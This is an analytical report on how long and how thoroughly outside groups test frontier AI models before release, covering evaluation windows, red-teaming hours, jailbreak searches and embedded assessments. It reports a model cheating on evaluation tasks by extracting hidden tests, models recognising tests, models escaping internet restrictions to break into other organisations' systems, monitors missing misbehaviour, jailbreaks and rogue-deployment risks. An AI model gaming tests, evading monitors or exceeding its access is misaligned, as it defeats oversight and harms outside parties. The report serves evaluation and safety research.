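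Most lists of testing times leave out evaluators that had no access. This includes miclchen's list, which records only durations. An average of the published times would therefore miss the largest reduction, which is to no access at all. UK AISI can still test Mythos 5.1 if it gets access after release, but its findings would come too late to change the safeguards before the first customers use the model.

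### Early checkpoints and final versions

A developer that wants to give evaluators more time usually has to give them an earlier version of the model, because the final version may exist for only a few days before launch. Evaluators given little time may also get an earlier version, as when METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release.

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 shows the trade-off between testing early and testing the final model. SecureBio finished testing on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI published the system card, which left OpenAI time to act on the findings. But SecureBio had split its eight days between two checkpoints, and both differed slightly from the model OpenAI deployed. It planned to repeat the tests on the deployed model and report any differences.

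OpenAI gave other evaluators of GPT-5.5 versions closer to the finished product. UK AISI and CAISI each received a checkpoint that OpenAI called representative of the launch version, along with one that refused fewer requests, and Apollo received a checkpoint representative of the final model. OpenAI names five outside organisations that evaluated GPT-5.5 but gives dates only for SecureBio, so readers can't tell from the card whether the others had more time or less, perhaps because they waited for a later version.

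A few extra days might sometimes matter more than which checkpoint an evaluator receives. UK AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI then made several changes to them. UK AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI could presumably have fixed this and sent another version if there had been time, though it does not say how close to launch the problem was found.

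For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint and the "railfree" version, which seems to have the usual refusals removed. METR published its report on 26 June 2026, 13 days before the date on OpenAI's full system card. However, OpenAI released the model in stages. It first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the American government's request, and said it would continue testing during this preview. An evaluator could therefore have worked on the model after the first outside users had it and still have finished "before release" to the general public.

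### The Axios report of July 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, "in some cases just days instead of weeks". Axios did not name the testers, developers or models, so readers cannot check the claim against a row of the table.

The table makes it plausible that some evaluators had only days. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and SecureBio spent eight days testing GPT-5.5 in April. Testing periods this short also occurred before 2026. METR had less than a week with o1-preview in 2024 and a week with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. A tester might reasonably describe a week as a sharp cut from the three weeks METR had with GPT-5, but might see no change if comparing it with o1-preview.

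The most recent dated test in the table ended on 9 April, about three months before the Axios article, so the table would not show whether windows shrank in May or June. It may also contain too few short windows in general, because developers and evaluators choose which durations to publish. A company has little reason to publicize that it gave an evaluator two days, and evaluators may also prefer not to disclose it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". Chan sees this dependence as the underlying cause of the short windows and the limits on access.

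Those limits can leave testers with less usable time than a window's dates suggest. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that they soon reach its usage cap and cannot run large tests before release. A thorough test can require a lot of usage. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated corporate network, it made ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion tokens in total. If several teams on a shared connection want to run tests of that size, each may spend much of its week waiting.

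More days would not solve every problem in the article, because an evaluator that can't afford to build a test gains little from extra time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, had been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, using serious software flaws that nobody had made public. He said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

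Some evaluators told Axios that they want to start testing during training instead of just before public release. A week before the article, OpenAI models undergoing safety testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, argued that a capable model with bad intentions would do harm during training or internal testing, before any customer had used it. If he is right, lengthening the access window before public release is the wrong change, or at least not the only one needed.

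Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. It published the system card six weeks later. Outside evaluators tested the AI research skills of an early snapshot. Anthropic reports that the model was "severely time constrained" in these tests and could complete only a limited number of experiments because the tasks take a long time to run. Anthropic does not say when the tests took place, so it is unclear whether the testers could have used more of the six weeks.

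Developers have since added more checks before internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before more of the company's staff can use it as a coding agent. OpenAI runs these checks itself, and an outside evaluator given access shortly before launch would arrive after they had ended.

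## What evaluators could establish in the time they had

Evaluators who have access to a model for only a short time tend to keep the test runs and cut the preparation and checking, so a rushed evaluation can still produce a set of scores that looks complete.

### From access to a finding

METR (2024) published guidelines for testing what a model can do on its own. The evaluator first needs a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools, see the results and continue over many steps. METR also recommends some basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions and makes a reasonable attempt at the task.

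The evaluator then runs the model on practice tasks and looks at why it fails. Some failures have little to do with ability, such as when the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds or submits an answer without checking it. METR calls these failures spurious and wants evaluators to fix all of them. If the model fails because it misunderstands a difficult technical idea, the evaluator should try to improve its performance on the practice tasks but not correct any such failures in the final test. Some cases are awkward because a habit helps on one task and hurts on another, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. The evaluator repeats this process until they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or at least the five biggest causes.

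The final test begins only then, on tasks the evaluator has not tuned the model for. New spurious failures will turn up, and the evaluator has to fix and rerun those attempts or count them as successes. METR also tells evaluators to look for odd patterns in the scores. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on six attempts at the same task, the task may be faulty or a lucky guess may be enough to pass it. An evaluator who ran the task only once would not see this pattern. Finally, someone reads every run that fell short of the best score, writes down what went wrong, and declares that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to find one.

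METR described these recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet followed them in a full evaluation, but they are still a useful list of what an evaluator can cut. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the particular model or rerun failed tests. These steps are the most likely to reveal that the first score was too low.

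In its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR read many of the failed runs of an earlier checkpoint and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required something its scaffold could not do. Without those tasks, the estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. This 28% increase is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which ranged from 75 minutes to almost six hours. GPT-5's estimate rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models did not change. METR also tried two other scaffolds, which seemed to do worse than its own, but infrastructure problems kept it from running them on exactly the same tasks. The comparison between scaffolds therefore remained uncertain, though resolving it probably would not have changed METR's conclusion.

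### Six days with o1-preview

METR's work on o1-preview in September 2024 left larger issues unresolved. OpenAI (2024) reports in its system card for the o1 models that METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, eight days before the near-finished one. METR therefore had two weeks with models from this family, but only six days with the later version.

With a simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It seemed to struggle with tools and to respond badly when something went wrong. Yet it seemed better than those models at writing code in one go, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections, which is good reason to suspect that the setup lowered its score.

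METR adapted the scaffold to o1-preview's strengths. It had o1-preview advise other models instead of doing everything itself, and it had the agent choose among several options at each step. After a few days of these changes, the agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so the gain came at least partly from fitting the scaffold to o1-preview.

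If METR had stopped after its first attempt, it would have reported that OpenAI's new model, o1-preview, was worse than existing models at working on its own. A few days of work on tooling removed that gap, and nobody knows what effect a few more days would have had. METR thought that only a small proportion of the remaining failures came from fundamental limits of the model, and believed its results understated what the model could do with more computation or a little fine-tuning.

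METR reported that o1-preview did not exceed the best public model in its tests, but that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The second finding matters more for a release decision. A failure shows only that the model could not do the task with that scaffold on that attempt. To argue that a model cannot do something, an evaluator needs to have tried roughly as hard to get the model to do it as future users will. METR had evidence that it had not, because many of the failures looked fixable.

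METR also gave o1-preview seven difficult AI research tasks, and the adapted agent made non-trivial progress on two. This was somewhat below the best public model, but the comparison was rough because METR had problems with the speed of its connection to o1-preview. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's own tests and rated the o1 models low risk for autonomy. METR had found nothing that contradicted this rating, but it could not offer much support for it without an upper bound on the models' capabilities.

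### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

In preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, meaning no flagrant case of the model acting against its developers' intentions. But the model's output often included statements that it believed it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo could not have solved this problem by repeating the same tests, and later had the same problem with GPT-5.5.

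Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore decided against a formal assessment. In a statement in Anthropic's system card, Apollo said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

This was a sensible decision. A formal report saying that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment would have been accurate, but many readers would have taken it as a pass. It is unclear whether a longer window would have been enough, since Apollo did not say how many weeks it needed and the new experiments might not have worked.

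UK AISI got more definite results from Opus 4.6 in only three working days. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no instance of this. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. However, it was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising evaluations. When UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

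That is a subtle finding for three days' work. UK AISI probably managed it because it had a suitable set of tasks ready and could compare the new model with two older ones. Apollo ran different tests, which may be why it saw the model talk about being tested much more often than UK AISI did. But the finding weakens the reassuring result about sabotage. UK AISI warned that the model might behave differently if it had a real opportunity, that it might sabotage research, but only very rarely, and that the tests covered a limited number of scenarios. Apollo and UK AISI had much the same doubt about what good behaviour in a test could show, but UK AISI published its results with that caveat, while Apollo preferred not to give a verdict.

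### The case for longer windows

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. In that time they can try basic prompts and standard red-teaming methods, run public benchmarks and get a rough idea of what the model can do. With longer access, they can design tests for the particular model, debug them and repeat them enough times to get statistically reliable results. Charnock and colleagues expect this to make evaluators less likely to miss a danger or overestimate one.

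The o1-preview case supports them, as does OpenAI's experience with GPT-4, where testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. UK AISI's work on Opus 4.6 is a partial counterexample, because its finding about test recognition was not obvious but took much less than a week. The difference seems to be that UK AISI had its questions ready, whereas METR had to work out what to do about o1-preview's unexpectedly low scores.

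Charnock and colleagues concede that longer windows have drawbacks besides the risk that the model changes too much during testing. Longer windows may delay releases, and they require the developer's staff to spend more time overseeing the evaluation.

Waiting for outside testers to evaluate a finished model could delay its release considerably. Under the European Union's code of practice, 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5. If it had waited four weeks for outside testers after finishing the model, the wait would have taken up more than a third of that gap.

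Testing an earlier checkpoint would avoid the delay, but a model's capabilities can change even near the end of its development. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 2.5% of professional-level hacking challenges when it had 12 attempts at each. OpenAI reports that the final version solved 7.3%. On high-school-level challenges, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.0%. An evaluator who had tested only the near-final version would have underestimated the released model's hacking ability, no matter how long the testing lasted.

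Evaluators who test an early version of a model can later check whether their findings hold for the final one. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. Such a check takes some time with the finished model, but presumably much less than a full evaluation. Giving outside evaluators a long period with early checkpoints and a short one with the final version would therefore provide much of the benefit of a long evaluation without delaying the release by its full length. The developer's staff would still have to support the evaluators throughout.

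### How long the runs alone can take

Suppose an evaluator has 228 tasks, the number in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, and runs the model six times on each. If each run takes eight hours and 100 can run at once, the 1,368 runs would use up just over four and a half days of the testing window.

That makes 1,368 runs and 10,944 hours in total. If the computers work day and night and nothing breaks, doing 100 runs in parallel would take about 109 hours, or 4.6 days, not counting the time to analyse the results.

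Apart from the number of tasks, these figures are invented, and METR's own evaluations may look quite different. Six runs per task is slightly low, since Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR usually does around eight. An average of eight hours per run is probably too high. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a skilled human eight hours or more, and the model's running time may differ from the human's. If those 31 tasks took the model eight hours each and the others took one hour, the evaluator would finish all six runs of every task in a little over a day.

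The total is very sensitive to the other assumptions, as the table shows.

| Case | Running time |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 4.6 days |
| Eight runs of each task instead of six | 6.1 days |
| 24 hours a run instead of eight | 13.7 days |
| 25 parallel runs instead of 100 | 18.2 days |
| 24 hours a run and 25 parallel runs | 54.7 days |

Testing more capable models requires longer tasks, which pushes the evaluator towards the third case. A rate limit, like the usage caps that testers described to Axios, leads to the fourth. If four teams share a connection that can handle 100 runs, each team can use 25, and a job that would have taken less than five days takes two and a half weeks.

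Rate limits can also make runs fail. METR's guidelines give the example of a model that is rate-limited while using an online service, which times out before the model can continue. Because this failure is spurious, the evaluator ought to rerun the task, but the rerun is subject to the same rate limits.

Even the original 4.6 days would be a problem for an evaluator with a six-day window, as METR had for o1-preview. If it found a fault in its scaffold after running the whole suite, it would have less than a day and a half to fix the fault and repeat 4.6 days of runs. It could instead rerun a sample of the tasks, or publish the first scores with a warning. A careful team would test the scaffold on a few tasks first, but this would also use some of the six days.

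Evaluators can save time by letting the model use fewer tokens on each attempt. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used in its evaluations, and found that the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. A lower limit would have saved a lot of running time without changing the score much, but METR could be sure of this only after trying the higher one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of extra time

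GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR evaluated it in June 2026, a problem that more running time would not have resolved. In some runs the model slipped code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

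The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

| How METR scored runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method has a drawback. If METR counts the runs as failures, it may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly. If it counts them as successes, it gives the model credit for finding the answer instead of doing the work. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a very capable model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

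Seven months earlier, the same choice had not changed METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

With another two weeks, METR could have run GPT-5.6 Sol many more times, which would have reduced the random error in each estimate. But the model would presumably have kept cheating, and METR would still have had to decide which estimate to believe. Repairing the tests would have been more useful. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts can affect how much a model cheats, so it could have rewritten the instructions, closed the loopholes and tried again. It could do some of this before receiving a model, though it may not know where all the loopholes are until a model exploits them.

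METR also needed longer, harder tasks, which more time with a model would not provide. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved too much of it for it to measure them well. Once a model is public, METR can test it without a launch deadline, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay its measurements or cause it to skip some models.

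METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it. The judgment may well be right, but an independent evaluator relied partly on the developer's own figures because its main measurement had failed.

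OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving inside the company. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that worse behaviour would also come to light. If a later model appears to misbehave less, it may be better aligned, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR did not think any ordinary pre-release evaluation could tell which, and wrote that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

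## People, hours and machine time spent on testing

Between March 2023 and August 2025, the number of outsiders OpenAI recruited to test a new model grew about eightfold. The company reported more than 50 outside experts for GPT-4, more than 100 outside red teamers for GPT-4o and over 400 outside testers and experts for GPT-5. These headcounts don't show how long each person spent testing, but OpenAI also published the total hours for GPT-5.

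| Model | People or groups | What they did | Hours published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | More than 50 outside experts | Red teaming | 10 to 40 each, from press interviews with more than a dozen |
| GPT-4o | More than 100 outside red teamers | Red teaming | None |
| GPT-5 | Over 400 outside testers and experts | Red teaming | More than 9,000 in total |
| GPT-5 | More than 70 Microsoft experts | Red teaming | None |
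| GPT-5.5 | Three SecureBio experts | Conversations with the model about biology | About 22 in total |
| GPT-5.5 | Nearly 200 early-access partners | Ordinary use, with feedback | None with the figure |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private red-teaming organisations | Searching for jailbreaks | None |

Every row is about an OpenAI model, so the table can't show whether Anthropic, Google or Meta use more testers or fewer.

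### The 9,000 hours on GPT-5

CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts across all the red-teaming campaigns. That averages roughly 22 hours each, or a little under three eight-hour days. At 1,800 hours per full-time employee per year, the total is about five person-years. Doing the same work in four weeks would take about 56 people working full time.

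The average is approximate because both numbers are minimums ("more than" and "over"). Very few testers may have worked close to that many hours. If 40 specialists had each worked 100 hours, for example, the other 360 people would have averaged about 14 hours, much less than the overall average.

Still, 22 hours is well within the range of 10 to 40 that GPT-4's testers reported. If all 50 or so of them were in that range, they worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, and the outside red teaming of GPT-5 took 4.5 to 18 times as many hours. OpenAI seems to have got this increase by recruiting more people, with each person doing about as much as before. A larger group brings more specialities and more ideas for attacks, but it is less obviously useful for finding problems that an expert notices only after weeks with a model.

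OpenAI also had to spread the 9,000 hours across several priorities, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, biological weapons and the planning of violent attacks. An even split among those four would have given each 2,250 hours, or a bit over one person-year. The quoted total has no breakdown, so OpenAI may have divided the time very differently.

The most important omission is the work of OpenAI's own staff. CyberScoop reports that the company's internal red team also tested GPT-5 for weeks, but the published total covers only outsiders. Ten employees working full time for four weeks would add 1,600 hours, and a hundred would add 16,000, so OpenAI's share could be a small addition to the published total or most of the real one. Somebody also had to recruit the 400 outsiders, read their submissions, change the safeguards and check that the changes worked. The published total is for red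 teaming, and it isn't clear whether it includes the weeks METR spent measuring what GPT-5 could do on its own.

Other security researchers reported weaknesses in GPT-5 within five days of its release. SPLX, a company that sells AI red teaming, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the model and gave the default version a security score of 2.4%. NeuralTrust, another security company, got past the model's restrictions by steering it gradually through a story, without making an openly malicious request.

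SPLX mostly measured something other than what the 9,000 hours of testing covered, so its results don't show that those hours were wasted. It tested whether a business could safely build on the model with no further instructions, including whether the model would promote a competitor's products, and the scores improved a great deal once SPLX added protective instructions. SPLX also has a commercial interest in finding problems. NeuralTrust's result is more awkward for OpenAI, because jailbreaks were one of the priorities the outside testers had spent their time on.

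### Numbers that count something else

The 70-plus people at Microsoft were security and safety specialists, but the size of the team doesn't show how much time they spent. If all 70 worked full time for three of the "several weeks" that the team spent on GPT-5, they put in 8,400 hours, nearly as many as the 400 outsiders. If each contributed one day, the total was 560 hours. It is also unclear whether OpenAI included them among the 400, so adding the two figures to get 470 testers might count some people twice.

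OpenAI wrote that before releasing GPT-5.5 it collected feedback on real use cases from nearly 200 early-access partners, which it listed separately from its targeted red teaming in cybersecurity and biology. A partner may be a whole company, so 200 partners could mean thousands of people. These people were using the model for their own work rather than red teaming it. They might notice that it deletes a file it should have kept, but they would have little reason to spend a week trying to extract instructions for growing a virus. GPT-5's 400 testers and GPT-5.5's 200 partners were doing different things, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI halved its testing.

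System cards also include counts of experts who may never have used the new model. To judge whether a score on a biology test is worrying, a developer needs to know how well people do on it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 uses several such comparisons:

- SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts to answer its questions on laboratory troubleshooting. They averaged 22.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%.
- Nineteen scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience took a test on finding errors in published protocols. OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 54%, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 43.5%.
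- Twelve more PhD experts took a similar test based on unpublished protocols. The threshold there was 36.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.0%.

This labour is easy to miss because a developer pays for it once and reuses the resulting tests many times. For the third test, scientists wrote out 52 procedures from their own laboratories, added three questions to each and had other experts review them. OpenAI can give every new model those 156 questions with almost no further human work. The saving lasts only while the tests stay hard enough. OpenAI thinks models have already come close to the ceiling on the third test, so it will have to pay experts to write another.

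### Staff at the evaluators and the developers

METR has been growing quickly. In its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026, it wrote that it was investing heavily in hiring. By June, it had recruited researchers from leading PhD programmes, hired some of its infrastructure contractors as employees and appointed a chief operating officer. Neither progress report includes a staff total or a budget.

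*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 contributors to METR's evaluations of public models. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices in October. The two groups may overlap, and a listed contributor may have worked for a day or for months, so adding the two numbers would not give the size of METR's testing staff.

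The minimum number of models each evaluator has tested is easier to establish. The table lists models released between September 2025 and November 2026 that each organisation is known to have tested. Evaluators may have tested others, and some of the testing may have happened after release.

| Evaluator | Models | Minimum number |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5; GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Six |
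| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol; Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Five |
| Apollo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6; GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Four |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Four |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6; GPT-5.5 | Three |

Organizations testing the same model can do very different amounts of work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI measured hacking ability, looked for sabotage of safety research, studied how easily a monitor could follow the model's reasoning, and attacked the safeguards, while SecureBio covered only biology.

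Even with every organisation's full budget, we could not work out how much each spends on testing a model, because testing is only part of what they do. Between March and June 2026, METR also published a risk report covering internal models at four companies, reviewed companies' own risk assessments, surveyed the automation of AI research and released software for running large evaluations. Dividing METR's budget by the number of models it tested would count all of that work as testing.

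The developers' own testers are missing from every headcount above. In its overview of GPT-5.6's safeguard testing, OpenAI mentions "expert humans" alongside external testers but does not say how many there were. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI staff labelled 84 real transcripts by hand to measure how well its automated monitor detected misbehaviour by coding agents. For GPT-5.6, the company built a debugging test from 41 faults in its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. This work plainly took skilled labour, but we can't infer from it whether a developer's testing team has 20 people or 500.

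### GPT-5.6 and 700,000 GPU hours

OpenAI has disclosed more about machine time. It reported using over 700,000 "A100e GPU hours" on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models, and the A100 is one that Nvidia introduced in 2020. The "e" stands for "equivalent", meaning that OpenAI converted the time on whichever chips it used into the time an A100 would have needed. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without the attacker redesigning it for each one.

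We can't work out how long the search lasted from the 700,000 A100 hours alone, because that depends on how many chips ran at once. It would have taken about 80 years on one chip, 29 days on 1,000, and less than three days on 10,000.

OpenAI used three broad methods. In optimisation-based search, a program changes an attack and keeps the changes that bring it closer to success. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model learns what works by receiving a reward when its attack succeeds. In test-time search, the attacker tries many approaches and follows up the most promising, without learning permanently.

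A jailbreak is much less useful to a criminal if it makes the model less capable, so OpenAI also tested the jailbroken model on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With all blocking turned off, the best jailbreak the search had found barely lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, from 83.6% to 83.0%. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the same jailbreak. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and repeated the test, and the model solved none.

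This is a good result against that attack, but weaker evidence about the next one. UK AISI also attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds while OpenAI made repairs. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

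OpenAI's hundreds of thousands of GPU hours of testing therefore did not prevent attacks that a skilled outside team, UK AISI, could develop in less than a day. Unlike a real attacker, UK AISI could read the reasoning of the system that monitored the conversation, had the exact wording of the policy, and learned immediately which messages had set off the filters. Someone without that information would presumably need longer.

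The four private red-teaming organisations had similar advantages. They had access from 3 June, five weeks before the system card came out, and OpenAI reports that before launch it dealt with everything they found. They used both people and automated tools, which makes human and machine effort hard to separate. An expert might spend an hour setting up a program that then uses a whole night of machine time. OpenAI has published neither the labour hours nor the machine time for these firms.

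In September, OpenAI estimated that "one measured portion" of its automated red teaming of GPT-6 Astra used 200,000 A100-equivalent hours. This is less than a third of the earlier figure, but the two aren't comparable, because the new estimate counts only the computation Astra used to answer the attacks. It leaves out the models that devised the attacks, any others that helped, and the rest of the campaign. OpenAI also said that its newer attacking programs achieve more with the same computation, so even a complete figure could fall while the testing improved.

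All of these hours went into attacking safeguards, but testing what a model can do also takes machine time. In one of GPT-5.6's tests, the model had to improve small AI models by training them further. There were 12 combinations of model and task, each allowed five hours on one H100, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. A single pass could therefore use up to 60 H100 hours, plus the computing needed to run GPT-5.6 itself. Another test had 869 hacking challenges, and its longer version allowed up to six hours for each. One full pass could take up to 5,214 hours of running time, although many challenges can run at once.

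### What automation leaves to people

Automated red teaming mostly replaces repetitive work, though it now also finds some new attacks. A human red teamer who found a promising trick once had to reword it dozens of times, send each version, read the replies and record which ones worked. A program can do all of this, and can retry every old trick whenever the model changes. OpenAI used automation to rerun jailbreaks from earlier testing on GPT-6 Astra and to generate systematic variations on known attacks. Its automated search also found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits.

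Automation also allows testing on a scale that would be impractical by hand. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and used software to label the misbehaviour. At five minutes each, a person would need about 4,500 hours to read them all, half the total time that GPT-5's outside red teamers spent on testing.

People still choose which harms to look for, write the rules for what counts as harmful help, and check that the automated grader applies them sensibly. The grader's ratings also determine which cases people see. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and OpenAI said in its account of GPT-5.5 that human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. Staff had judged 63 of the hand-labelled transcripts to be borderline level 3. The monitor rated these at 3 or higher only 69% of the time, so reviewers who relied on it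 would have missed nearly a third.

The monitor did worse with kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't cover. OpenAI tested this by removing one category at a time from the instructions and giving the monitor examples from that category. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half of them at level 3. It would therefore usually rate an unfamiliar problem as somewhat suspicious, but not highly enough for the problem to reach the people who could recognise it. OpenAI said it was working on ways to send unusual low-rated cases to reviewers, which would help but would also take more of the reviewers' time.

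A person may also be needed to notice that an automated result is odd. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that asks a model to help evade the screening meant to stop people from buying dangerous DNA sequences. SecureBio tested an early version without the separate filters that OpenAI puts around the model, and found that the model itself rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested the same way. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on the task. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been protected anyway. But an automated test of the finished product would not have revealed the problem. Finding it took a separate test and someone who remembered how earlier models had behaved.

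GPU hours can't be added to testers' hours, and 700,000 of them can't be converted into an equivalent number of testers. The number of attacks a GPU can try in an hour depends on the size of the model under test and on how much reasoning it produces before answering. If a new model needs twice as much computation for each answer, the same million attacks will take twice as many GPU hours, but the testing will be no more thorough. The attacks may also be nearly identical. A program can spend 10,000 hours on variations of one idea that an expert would have dropped quickly.

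At invented prices of $100 an hour for an expert and $1 an hour for an A100, the outside red teaming of GPT-5 would have cost about $900,000 and the jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 about $700,000. The similar totals would not mean that OpenAI had tested the two models about equally well, because most of the first sum would have paid for people to explore a wide range of harms, while the second would have paid for a very intensive search for one kind of weakness.

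## Assessments inside companies that run for weeks or longer

Most of the hours counted so far went into testing models that a developer was about to release. Some evaluators think testing should happen at other times instead, or at least as well. Since early 2026 a few of them have carried out embedded assessments, in which outsiders work, usually in a developer's offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and records.

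### The case against testing only before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing just before launch can come too late, because a powerful AI model can harm people before anyone outside the company has used it. Thieves could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, either in training or while working for the company's own staff. Testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, because the main danger is to the customer, and for AI when the danger comes from what customers do with it.

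METR thought tests before release were probably necessary because they can prevent many harms by outside users, but it considered other measures far more neglected. At a minimum, it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before their own staff began using a model widely.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during internal testing, when OpenAI's models got round the restrictions on their internet access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI as saying that it temporarily slowed model development as a result, and that this greatly hampered its research. They add that Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

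Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing, but giving evaluators an earlier checkpoint might not have been enough. The models did the damage during a test. An outsider sending prompts to the same checkpoint over the internet might have learned a lot about the model, but very little about whether OpenAI's test environment could contain it.

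Apollo similarly says that many risks depend as much on the company's controls and procedures as on the model. It also argues that final tests are hard to interpret when models are aware they are being tested, as Apollo had found with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders who can examine a series of checkpoints may be able to see this awareness develop. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which the share of cases where OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. An evaluator with only the last checkpoint would see the higher figure but not the rise, and might see no mentions if a model had learned by then to stop making them.

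### Four companies in thirteen weeks

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, and non-public information about how their staff used AI and how they monitored that use. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the company's efforts to stop it.

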